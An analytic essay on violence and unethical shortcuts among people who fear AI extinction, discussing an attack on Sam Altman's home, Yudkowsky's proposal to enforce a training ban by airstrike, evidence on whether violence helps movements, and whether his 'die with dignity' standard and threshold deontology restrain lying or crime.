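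*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds a common pattern in earlier violence against new technologies. People believed the technology was doing concentrated harm, saw institutions as closed to their complaints, and could identify particular individuals to blame. Kirchner's reported remark about nonviolence fits the second condition, since he had told Hall that the movement was going too slowly. If his case is typical, the dangerous change in the rare person who turns to violence is the loss of faith in peaceful methods, which can happen without any change in their estimate of the risk. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

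### Force used by governments

Yudkowsky's critics often quote an essay he wrote for TIME in March 2023, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought six months was far too short and proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also proposed a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. Governments would track sales of the specialised chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

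Yudkowsky returned to the subject after the attack on Altman's home. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxation rests on a gun to somebody's head, since a person who keeps refusing to pay will eventually face armed police. As a boy, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still thinks government rests on force, but he now distinguishes between two kinds of violence.

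There are good reasons to distinguish government force from private violence. A law tells people in advance what it forbids, so they can avoid force by complying. Officials have to justify using force to courts, voters or allies, and can call it off if the other side backs down. A private attacker gives victims no rule to follow and doesn't have to justify the attack to anyone beforehand. In the online discussion of the TIME essay, one commenter was wary of people acting on forecasts that most experts reject, but thought it much less objectionable to recommend such action to governments, because governments will also hear from experts with more typical views. Requiring many people to agree also weakens the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to be taken because one member of a group misjudges it and can act alone.

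Several critics find the distinction too thin. The engineer John Alioto argued on a podcast after the attack that the TIME essay was violent rhetoric and had helped to create the moment. The host, Liron Shapira, answered that people like him do act as though extinction were an urgent risk, but are not calling for lawless violence. Shapira seems right, because a reader would have to ignore nearly everything the essay proposed to take it as permission to attack a company.

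A stronger criticism is that the essay goes beyond enforcing a treaty, because it would allow strikes on countries that never signed one. Police can arrest a man who dislikes the law because he lives under a government with authority over him, but no government has that authority over sovereign states. Unless the UN Security Council authorised it, an attack on such a country would look much more like war than like policing. Supporters replied that a country openly making biological weapons could also expect a response from the states that have banned them, whether or not it had signed the ban. They expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and pointed out that Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are little evidence of what would follow a strike on a country that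 does.

The proposal could make sense even to someone who thinks doom is unlikely, although other critics thought it required near certainty. In a hypothetical case, if enforcing a ban removed a 10% risk of extinction but created a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, it would save 800 million lives in expectation and lose 250 million. If the risk of extinction were only 1%, the ban would save 80 million lives, far fewer than the war would be expected to take. The two sides balance at a risk of about 3%, or about 6% if the ban only halved the danger. People who disagree about airstrikes may therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree about how well a ban would work, or how likely a strike would be to start a war.

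### Whether violence helps movements

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that set out to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, which contradicts the claim, sometimes made by people who defend violence, that peaceful protest never changed anything. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns did better mainly because they were larger, with about four times as many participants on average. Children, grandparents and cautious people can join a march or a boycott, and a regime finds it harder to keep its soldiers loyal when their relatives are in the crowd.

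Other researchers dispute how much the figures prove. Rebels may take up arms because peaceful protest is hopeless where they live, so violent campaigns could fail more often without violence being the cause. Chenoweth and Stephan accounted for factors such as the type of government, but they could not measure everything that makes a cause hopeless. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots tended to be associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. By Chenoweth's count in 2020, fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had.

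One man's attack on an executive's home has more in common with the terrorism Max Abrahms studied than with these campaigns. In 2006 Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as terrorist organisations, and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. He argued that this was because the public infers extreme aims from extreme methods and refuses to bargain. William Rose and Rysia Murphy objected that terrorism sometimes works, citing the 2004 Madrid bombings, after which Spain withdrew its troops from Iraq. Even if they are right about Madrid, a rare success in changing one government's foreign policy is weak evidence that violence could stop an international industry.

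A subtler defence of violence is that extremists, whom sociologists call a movement's radical flank, make moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. Those who learned that the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence supported the moderate group more, apparently because it seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

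Evidence from real events is mixed. Riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016 while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for the 15-M movement, which had begun as a peaceful protest against austerity, fell by about 12 percentage points afterwards. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, while peaceful civil rights protests had helped the Democrats. But Ryan Enos and colleagues found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

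The radical-flank experiments may not carry over to AI. Participants read about two groups and could easily tell them apart, whereas most people have barely heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. After the attack, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist because he had joined its public chat server. The experiments also measured what people thought of a moderate group shortly after reading about it. Slowing AI development requires legislation, and probably agreements between rival governments, which take much longer and depend on trust. Disruptive protest that hurts nobody might still do some good, but the evidence does not support the idea that attacking people would make AI safer.

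### Does predicting doom drive people to it?

After the attack, Altman shared a photograph of his family and called on everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when someone resorts to extreme action after Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She also said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even without a call for violence.

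In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky considers whether people who expect doom should hide it. An imagined reader suggests lying to keep everyone calm, so that the public won't panic and get in the way if an unexpected hope appears. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He wants to speak the truth "until the end", but he advises against running through the streets wailing of doom. He suggests that readers have their breakdown in private or with a trusted friend, because public hysteria would make people associate the truth with those who can't control themselves.

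His argument against lying is strong. If the danger is real, people can't act against it unless somebody tells them, and a movement that hid its real estimates would lose all credibility when they came out. Activists' silence would not remove the message either, since the frightened young man accused of trying to kill Sam Altman could have found the same forecast in Altman's own writing. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

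Weiss-Blatt's claim is still plausible for a few people. A forecast heard by tens of millions will reach some who are ill or desperate, and it may give their distress a target. But two alleged cases can't show how often this happens, or whether the same men would have fixated on something else without the forecast. Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

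Some ways of announcing the danger seem riskier than others, though nobody has tested this. People who hear that "AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop it" have something lawful to work for, unlike those who hear only that "survival is unattainable". That phrase comes from the summary at the top of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, although the rest of the post tells readers to keep working and stay honest. Kirchner said publicly that OpenAI's executives should be "charged with attempted murder of eight billion people", according to City Journal. He was calling for a prosecution, but he was also describing them as killers, and a listener who has given up on prosecutors may remember only that description. Speakers can avoid this kind of language without changing their estimates of the risk. Mowshowitz, who defends plain speaking, admits that it will become increasingly hard to convey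 how dire things are without encouraging threats. Hall has said that Stop AI will put more emphasis on the possibility of a better future.

The organisations condemned the attack immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. It also said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, although one from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which many peaceful campaigners could also have written.

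Stop AI had a clearer warning about Moreno-Gama, who joined its public forum some months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Members told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that nobody there heard from him again. The group's members could do more about Kirchner because they knew him personally. They searched for him, called the police and warned the AI companies that he might be dangerous. *You can't trust violence* is by someone who also expects AI to threaten everyone's life, and who telephoned the companies' security teams with the same warning.

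## Whether a dignity standard prevents unethical shortcuts

An unethical shortcut is a lie, crime, betrayal or act of violence that somebody excuses by claiming it might prevent catastrophe. Very few people who fear AI will consider attacking anyone, but many will get a chance to mislead a donor or a journalist to help the cause. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that people who aim to die with dignity will turn down such chances, and he gave himself as an example.

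### Why Yudkowsky called himself "relatively safe"

Yudkowsky wrote that he was a relatively safe person to be around while the world is ending. His reasons amount to a short argument:

1. He would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world.
2. No extreme and unethical act would really save the world.
3. He knows this, and he will still know it when somebody proposes the next such act.
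4. So he won't commit one.

The first step means that he would, at least in principle, compromise his ethics for enough in return. He wrote that they "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and he asked readers not to treat the post as a promise to play nice. He expected to play nice mostly because he didn't think he would ever have an option that made doing otherwise worthwhile.

Yudkowsky relied on side effects for the second step. Someone who robs a bank and gives the money to the poor has thought about the poor, but perhaps not about the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, or what would happen if everyone robbed banks for causes they believed in. He thinks anyone who counts all the consequences will find that the robbery does more harm than good, and he expects the same of crimes committed to save the world.

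The third step is the least certain, because a frightened person may forget what she knew when calm. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for trusting himself. He imagines a film in which a villain explains why some terrible act is necessary while the audience can see that it won't work, and he tries to listen to his own arguments as that audience would. He also follows a rule of probability that you can't reasonably expect new evidence to push your beliefs in a predictable direction. Someone who knows that desperate people usually find some scheme convincing, and that these schemes usually fail, learns very little when a scheme convinces her.

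He said "relatively" because he was comparing himself only with people who expect the end of the world and think it is their job to do something about it. He thought you would be even safer with somebody who had no idea what was coming and would cheerfully party with you until the end.

### Lying to raise money

Yudkowsky tests his argument on an imagined reader who wants to exaggerate how much hope there is, so that supporters will give more money and the reader's faction will be rich if a real hope appears. Yudkowsky objects that a real hope would be useless unless people acted on it together, and people who had been told comforting lies would have no reason to believe the liars when they finally told the truth.

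Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose an organisation's research gives humanity a 0.2% chance of survival, and lying to donors would double its budget and raise that to 0.4%. There is also a 2% chance of an unexpected hope, which would save humanity 40% of the time if people trusted the organisation but only 10% of the time if they had caught it lying. If it stays honest, the total chance of survival is

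0.2% + 2% × 40% = 1%.

If it lies, and there is an even chance that somebody finds out in time to ruin its reputation, the total is

0.4% + 2% × (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) = 0.9%.

So the lie does more harm than good, but it would improve humanity's chance of survival if the risk of exposure were below one in three. An organisation that put that risk at only 10% would calculate that lying raised humanity's chance to 1.14%.

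Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on a number that the liar has a motive to underestimate. His older essay *Ethical Injunctions* compares lies and self-deceptions to bets that may succeed for years but need to fail only once to undo all the good they did. If each lie has a 5% chance of coming out, someone who tells 20 has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The essay treats self-deception as the worse bet, because a person who doesn't know the truth can't even guess how much harm her mistake might do. One of its examples is someone who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. A fundraiser who has come to believe his own figures may likewise not notice that the research is failing.

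In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky also advised people who don't notice side effects without prompting to stop calculating consequences and ask themselves, in the ordinary way, whether something is right or wrong. His imagined reader belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and protests that effective altruists already know not to rob banks. Yudkowsky answers that the reader has just proposed the equivalent of robbing a bank.

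This is good advice for people who overlook side effects, if they realise it applies to them. But people who have missed a consequence usually think they have considered them all.

Honest people can also disagree about what counts as a lie. When Yudkowsky agreed at the end of the post that it was all an April Fool's joke, a commenter said this would be a lie if he thought the situation was so desperate. Yudkowsky replied that lies are meant to deceive, and that nobody is deceived when a man says he is a teapot. The commenter asked whether nine readers in ten had understood that the reassurance was false. Another commenter called the reassurance a "collusion" instead of a lie, because it was a favour to readers who would rather not believe him. That defence seems uncomfortably close to pretending that everything is fine, which Yudkowsky had rejected earlier in the post.

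### Whether counting in bits protects anyone

Two parts of the dignity standard might keep people from unethical shortcuts. One is its unit of measurement, humanity's log odds of survival in bits. The other is its quick test, "Is this a dignified way to die?"

The unit measures only survival, so a theft that adds a tenth of a bit earns as much dignity as honest research that adds the same amount. Counting in bits could therefore protect people only by making reckless gambles look unattractive. Yudkowsky didn't work through such a gamble, and the examples here are not his.

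Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and somebody proposes a plan that is equally likely to raise it to 3% or cut it to 0.1%. The plan would raise the overall chance to 1.55%, the average of the two. That is a gain of 0.64 bits, or about 44 million expected lives, so a person who counts in bits should favour the plan.

She could reach the opposite answer by scoring each outcome separately. Going from 1% to 3% adds 1.61 bits, and going from 1% to 0.1% loses 3.34, so on average she loses 0.86 bits. This way of scoring looks like a useful brake on desperate people. But it has the reverse effect on somebody who thinks humanity will probably survive:

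| | From 1% survival | From 90% survival |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely results | 3% or 0.1% | 99% or 70% |
| Overall chance of survival | 1.55% | 84.5% |
| Change in bits, using the overall chance | +0.64 | −0.72 |
| Average change in bits, scoring each result separately | −0.86 | +0.76 |

Starting from 90%, the gamble loses about 440 million lives in expectation, but a person maximizing expected bits would still take it. Each percentage point adds more bits near certainty, so rising to 99% gains more bits than falling to 70% loses, even though the fall is much larger in percentage points.

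A commenter on the 2022 post noticed the same problem. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a sure 0.5%, yet anyone who averages the log odds will choose the sure 0.5%. The commenter added that people who score this way might avoid finding things out. Suppose a test could reveal whether humanity's chance of survival is 1.9% or 0.1%, with both equally likely. The average chance is still 1%, so taking the test puts nobody in more danger, but it lowers the expected score by about 1.2 bits. This would be an odd measure of dignity, because it penalises people for learning the truth, and Yudkowsky thinks dignity consists largely in facing the truth.

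Yudkowsky answered by comparing survival to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should refuse one that has a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of bankrupting her, because she can't play again after a bankruptcy. Similarly, if humanity will have many chances to multiply its odds of survival by some factor, people can reasonably measure progress in bits, each of which is a doubling of the odds. He agreed that absolute probability is what matters in the long run, and that bits are a short-term substitute while the odds are very low.

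This is a fair defence of bits as a way to keep score, but it does little to discourage a desperate gamble. Imagine that the gamble starting from 1% came up repeatedly, and that each win multiplied the odds of survival by about three while each loss divided them by about ten. These are humanity's average chances of survival if somebody took it every time:

| Number of gambles taken | Average chance of survival |
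|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.55% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 0.9% |

After ten gambles, humanity would be left with less than a 0.1% chance about five times in six, but rare winning streaks would raise the average chance to 3.2%. Repeated gambling becomes worse than doing nothing only after more than twenty rounds. People tempted by a desperate plan generally think they have one last chance, so the bankroll argument gives them no reason to refuse the plan.

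A person who uses the unit correctly will approve the same plans as someone who tries to maximise the chance of survival, whether or not those plans hurt anyone. If a dignity standard prevents unethical acts, it must do so through the quick test and the beliefs people bring to it.

### What the word "dignity" rules out

Yudkowsky meant the quick test to give the same answer as the long calculation. In practice, people who ask whether a plan is a dignified way to die think about more than the odds. They may remember that desperate plans usually fail, or feel ashamed at the thought of lying to a friend. Yudkowsky invited such feelings when he wrote about what would look better on humanity's tombstone. A frightened person can rely on these feelings even when she can't estimate how a plan would affect human survival, and she is harder to argue out of them with a clever calculation.

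A dignity standard can mislead because "dignified" can also mean "respectable". Under Ladish's reply to the post, one commenter who liked the quick test warned that it works only if dignity means having acted sanely and cared about surviving, not if it means never making a fuss or looking strange. Someone who judged by appearances might object to a man on hunger strike outside an office, though he threatens nobody, and not to a director who falsely tells donors that the research is going well.

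The word "dignity" doesn't rule out violence either. Several of Ladish's readers thought of soldiers who fight on in a hopeless battle, and suggested "die fighting with dignity" or "die with honor" as better slogans. They meant persistence, and none recommended an attack. But a man who already thinks of himself as a soldier might find it dignified to die attacking an AI company. Yudkowsky could tell him that the attack wouldn't improve humanity's odds, which is the second step of the original argument, but the dignity standard would restrain him only if he accepted that step.

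### The commenter who would break the rules

One commenter on the 2022 post disagreed, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight", and asked about desperate plans that people had previously rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky asked whether these plans would do serious damage if they failed. The commenter admitted that most would, but still had some hope for a campaign of unrestrained propaganda to get people to coordinate.

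Yudkowsky asked whether it wasn't obvious that this meant dying with less dignity. The commenter replied that dignity exists only in human minds and won't matter once there are none. The commenter added that the post assumed unethical strategies never work, but that people should break moral rules for even an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of success.

The commenter had a serious point, since a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone is worth 80,000 lives in expectation. Someone else replied that most people who think they have found a gain of that size are wrong, and that they have often found a loss instead. On this view, people who believe they have discovered an exception should treat that belief as a warning.

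Suppose a woman thinks a propaganda campaign would raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, but her estimates of such things are typically off by 1 in 1,000. Her likely error is a hundred times as large as the gain. If she knew nothing else about such campaigns, she should see a 49.6% chance that this one would make survival less likely. She can be certain that she would be deceiving people, but her estimate of the benefit is almost worthless, so she has to go by how deceptive campaigns usually turn out.

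The effects of honest work are just as hard to measure. An alignment researcher can't show that her next paper will add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of survival, and it might conceivably do harm. But a useless paper mostly wastes her own time, while a failed propaganda campaign may leave people unwilling to believe a true warning. It is therefore reasonable to ask for much better evidence before starting the campaign than before writing the paper.

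The commenter also suggested stopping the supply of advanced chips and shunning researchers who make AI more capable, to gain time. When asked how likely this was to work, the commenter admitted they were a poor judge of probabilities below 1%, but agreed that the odds were low. Another idea was to put an electrode in the pleasure centre of one researcher's brain and give a colleague the switch. Yudkowsky summed up the general plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway. He advised the commenter to step back and avoid harming the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a miracle.

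Not everything on this list was unethical. Governments, for example, could restrict chips by law. In 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that measures to buy time would succeed, or that a few more years would save anyone. Less than a year later, he called for limits on computing power in his TIME essay. His view of what is worth trying can evidently change quickly. This matters because his expectation that he will behave ethically rests on a similar judgement, that no unethical act would save the world.

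### When success looks possible

Yudkowsky won't break his ethics when he would fail anyway, but he might still do so if it would lead to success. He conceded that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics "if the world was actually going to be saved at the end".

He gave two reasons for refusing to lie. The first is that lies and crimes backfire, which should be about as true when humanity has a 50% chance of survival as when it has a 1% chance. The second, that it makes no sense to give up your integrity when everyone is going to die anyway, weakens as the odds improve.

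Two people might each believe that a lie would raise humanity's chance of survival, one from 1% to 1.5% and the other from 45% to 55%. The first would have a 98.5% chance of becoming a liar in a world that dies anyway, and Yudkowsky's question about why she should give up her integrity for so little may well stop her. The second would have a 55% chance of living in a world that survived, and he might believe that his lie saved it. If he would refrain from lying only when the world was likely to die anyway, he has little to stop him.

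Most people working on AI safety are closer to the second person, since they are far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. So are the leaders of AI companies who think careful development will probably go well. The temptation may be strongest for someone who believes that hiding one test result would give a trustworthy company a decisive lead over a reckless one. Telling her everything is doomed won't deter her, because she doesn't believe it.

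Yudkowsky's two reasons are also in tension with his advice on motivation. He tells discouraged researchers to value tiny improvements in the odds, but tells people tempted to lie that such improvements aren't worth their integrity. Both can be right if people value honesty for its own sake, because a gain that is worth an afternoon's work may not be worth betraying a friend. But log odds don't measure the harm to the friend, so people must already value honesty before they consult them. People who think certain moral rules must never be broken would refuse the lie at any odds, whether or not they were pessimists.

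Yudkowsky could reply that he never relied on the second reason alone, and that no unethical act would save the world even if survival were quite likely. But then he is safe to be around only as long as he keeps believing this and is right about each act he considers.

### A skill that Yudkowsky could not teach

The argument asks a lot of a person's judgement. Suppose that over ten years someone comes across 50 unethical schemes that look as if they might save the world, none of which would work, and that each time she has a 99% chance of seeing through it. Her chance of falling for at least one is

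1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If her error rate were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, she would still have a nearly 5% chance of eventually trying something terrible, as would anyone else with judgement that good. But one person's errors probably resemble one another, so some people would reject every bad scheme while others would keep falling for the same kind. That makes it more important to know whether people can learn to recognise such schemes.

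Yudkowsky gives little reason to expect a dignity standard to restrain other people. When his imagined reader remarks that some of his self-proclaimed fans do not seem relatively safe to be around, he answers that he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had realised. He found it hard to grasp emotionally that other people did not come up with the same reasoning by themselves. He suggests that his restraint may also come from growing up among science-fiction fans with broadly libertarian views, reading books in which people who throw away their ethics at the first sign of trouble are the villains. Adopting the slogan as an adult does not provide that upbringing.

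Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, after Raymond Arnold, a fellow member of the LessWrong forum, urged him to explain how he copes. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he described three methods, which he called "probably-irreproducible". First, as a writer, he finds the character driven mad by impending doom too clichéd to be worth playing, or as he put it, beneath his dignity. Second, he reminds himself that the end of the world is not a story about him. Third, he simply decides to stay sane.

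Yudkowsky says that on rare occasions he gets himself out of bed by picturing himself getting up a few seconds from now and letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't think he is deceiving himself. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself doing anything stupid or dramatic as catastrophe approaches. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that it would be natural to go mad may end up acting that way.

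This could plausibly help with unethical shortcuts too. A man who often tells himself that anyone in his position would eventually snap is rehearsing an excuse. But Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to recognise the mental events he was describing, and he told readers who couldn't find them not to look for a substitute. He also wrote that if someone does crazy things because of a chemical problem in the brain, medication is probably a faster and more effective remedy than clear thinking, which may not work at all. The lawyers for the man accused of attacking Altman's home say he was psychotic, and if they are right, a slogan was unlikely to have stopped him.

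Several commenters thought the essay made sanity sound too simple. One said that people who expect the end of the world may not know what a sane response would be, because nothing in their lives has prepared them for it. Yudkowsky offered a "base plan": "Stay still, die quietly." Anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. This is a fairly good precaution against unethical schemes, because a desperate person tends to compare her scheme with certain death, and the base plan makes her compare it with leaving everyone else's efforts undisturbed.

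Another commenter pointed out that avoiding the obvious clichés does not guarantee sanity, since many failures are quiet and never appear in fiction. This is a serious problem for the method of listening to oneself as a film audience would. Most people would recognise a speech about the necessity of murder, but they might not notice anything wrong with rounding up a success rate in a grant application.

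Fiction also has heroes who break the rules and turn out to be right. Some readers of the 2022 post cited such characters in reply, including the boy in Yudkowsky's own Harry Potter novel who builds a rocket to escape from the wizards' prison. A man planning a crime to save the world probably won't see himself as the villain. Yudkowsky's habit of imagining an audience protects him because he is suspicious of his own role in the story, but a person without that suspicion could imagine the audience approving of the crime.

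### Compared with playing to your outs

Ladish thought that "play to your outs" recommends the same strategy as dying with dignity, but the two slogans differ as safeguards against unethical shortcuts. Someone who asks whether a plan is dignified judges their own conduct, and may reject the plan even if it has some chance of working. Someone who asks whether it is an out considers only whether it could work.

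According to one commenter, the 2022 post was meant, among other things, to stop people from retreating into comfortable fantasies and from adopting extreme strategies that destroy trust without solving the problem. The commenter thought that talk of outs would encourage both mistakes, and that Ladish's brief warning against bad plans was not very reassuring. Ladish replied that he had pointed readers to Yudkowsky's warning and considered it sufficient.

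In the same discussion, he agreed that dying with dignity is the better frame for telling people not to do unethical things, and he accepted everything Yudkowsky had said on that subject. But he was a little frustrated that readers expected him to repeat it. To him, this was like having to add, in an essay about standing up to bullies, that you shouldn't murder them. He wished he lived in a world where nobody needed the reminder, but recognised that he might not.

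If Ladish's slogan is safe because readers can look up Yudkowsky's reasons, then those reasons are what protect them. People who hear only "play to your outs" or only "die with dignity" won't learn the reasons, though "die with dignity" does at least suggest restraint. One commenter on Ladish's post preferred the much plainer rule of not getting too clever. The commenter warned that a campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI would backfire, and told readers to promote alignment research and persuade their friends instead. This rule is less motivating than either slogan, but it is easier to follow, because people can usually tell that a plan is questionable or complicated even when they can't tell whether it would work.

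People can also use the two slogans for different purposes. Rob Bensinger thought a post about outs would not have achieved some of what Yudkowsky wanted, but he expected that once readers had taken in the warnings about dishonesty and wishful thinking, many of them would work better day to day by thinking about outs. This seems sensible, provided they still remember the warnings when a tempting plan comes along months later.

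### Evidence that either slogan changes conduct

No study appears to have tested whether either slogan makes anyone more honest or less violent. The available evidence is testimony, nearly all of it about mood and motivation. Ladish was very confident that the dignity frame was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that talk of outs helped people like him, and not very confident that it would be better for people in general. Arnold wrote that he had caught himself becoming melodramatic about the risk of extinction, and that Yudkowsky's advice simply not to do that had helped. None of them described a time when thinking about dignity stopped them from lying or committing a crime.

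The peaceful record of people who expect catastrophe is weak evidence that a dignity standard prevents unethical shortcuts, because most of them had rejected violence before 2022 and many have never read the post. Readers also choose whether to take the post seriously, so if those who admire the dignity standard turned out to be unusually honest, that might be because it appeals to honest people.

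Researchers could test whether the slogans affect how often people tell small lies for the cause. They might recruit people who think AI catastrophe is likely and randomly assign each of them to read about dignity, about outs, about a plain rule against lying, or about something unrelated. Each person would then roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers sending more money to an AI safety charity. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but about one in six people in an honest group would report a six, so researchers could estimate how many people were cheating if the share was much higher. Exaggerating a die roll is a far smaller wrong than deceiving the public, and people might behave differently when more was at stake. But Yudkowsky's imagined reader faced the same kind of temptation, to lie to raise money to save the world.

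## Whether the threat of extinction can justify breaking moral rules

Yudkowsky conceded that there might be an argument for breaking one's ethics if doing so would actually save the world. Moral philosophers have debated that argument for decades, mostly with war and terrorism in mind, and some think a great enough disaster can override even the rule against killing innocent people.

### Rules that give way

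Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore describe a hard case for deontologists, in which someone has hidden a nuclear device and a million people will die unless you torture an innocent person. Deontologists known as absolutists would refuse, because they agree with Kant, who endorsed the old saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. Many people think a morality that demands this must be mistaken.

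Threshold deontologists hold that you may not torture one person to save two others, but that if enough lives are at stake, the prohibition lapses and the act should be judged by its consequences. Some set one threshold for every rule. Others use a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a greater disaster to justify it, so a danger that would justify a lie might not justify a murder.

Someone who expects human extinction can make a strong case for breaking moral rules on this view. A philosopher who would allow torture to save a thousand people can hardly forbid it to save 8 billion. The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism or on concern for people not yet born. It also fits common sense, since almost anyone would tell one lie if they knew it would save humanity.

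Andreas Mogensen's *Staking our future* examines the principle that when the stakes are high, moral constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that effects on the far future matter most, use a more cautious premise. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument, it covers only acts that violate no serious moral constraint and require fairly little sacrifice from the person, so it can't be used to justify murder. But as *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out, moderate deontologists already accept that high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints.

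### Where the threshold lies

Alexander, who wrote the encyclopedia entry with Moore, is a leading critic of Moore's threshold deontology. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) describes the view as holding that a forbidden killing becomes permissible or even mandatory when a certain number of lives are at risk. He objects that any such number is arbitrary, with no reason to set the threshold at a thousand lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

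A threshold also produces odd results for cases near it. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least a thousand people, and 999 are in danger. You may not kill to save them. But if you push one more person into danger, you may then kill the innocent person and rescue everyone else, including the one you pushed. It is also unclear whether ordinary cost-benefit calculation takes over completely beyond the threshold or only in part. A sliding scale may give the same answers as a form of consequentialism that counts the wrongs you commit yourself more heavily.

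*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) considers the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and argues that whether the charge is fair depends on a more basic question about deontology. A simpler defence is that a threshold can be vague and still be real, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. This helps with the problem of choosing between 900 and 2,000, but not with the problem of the person you pushed. For extinction, the exact number hardly matters, because 8 billion lives would pass almost any threshold.

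It matters much more how the threshold treats probability. If it counts expected lives, an act reaches a threshold of a thousand lives when its chance of preventing extinction is

1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125, or 1 in 8 million.

Anyone who believed in a chance that small would be permitted to torture somebody, almost certainly for nothing. A rule that can be overridden so easily would protect very few people from someone who expects the end of the world. Threshold deontologists therefore have good reason to consider both how much is at stake and how likely the act is to work, as philosophers who write about war usually do.

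### Supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argued that a country's leaders may deliberately attack innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary and horrifying kind. A serious but distant danger doesn't qualify, and neither does imminent defeat in an ordinary war. Walzer thought people often use the word "emergency" to prepare their minds for brutality. He also rejected the British politician Stanley Baldwin's claim that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer replied that people can accept risks, and even die, rather than attack the innocent, and that we often say it is their duty to do so.

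Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, bombers were the only weapon Britain could use to attack Germany itself. But a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The British began aiming at city centres, and later at working-class housing. By Walzer's figures, the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism puts the number of civilians killed by British and American raids at about 600,000.

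Walzer thought the raids could be justified between the summers of 1940 and 1942 if stopping them would have made Germany's defeat much less likely. He described the decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. Anyone making such a wager must first study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives. By July 1942, Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways to win. The bombing continued, and most of its victims died after the emergency had passed.

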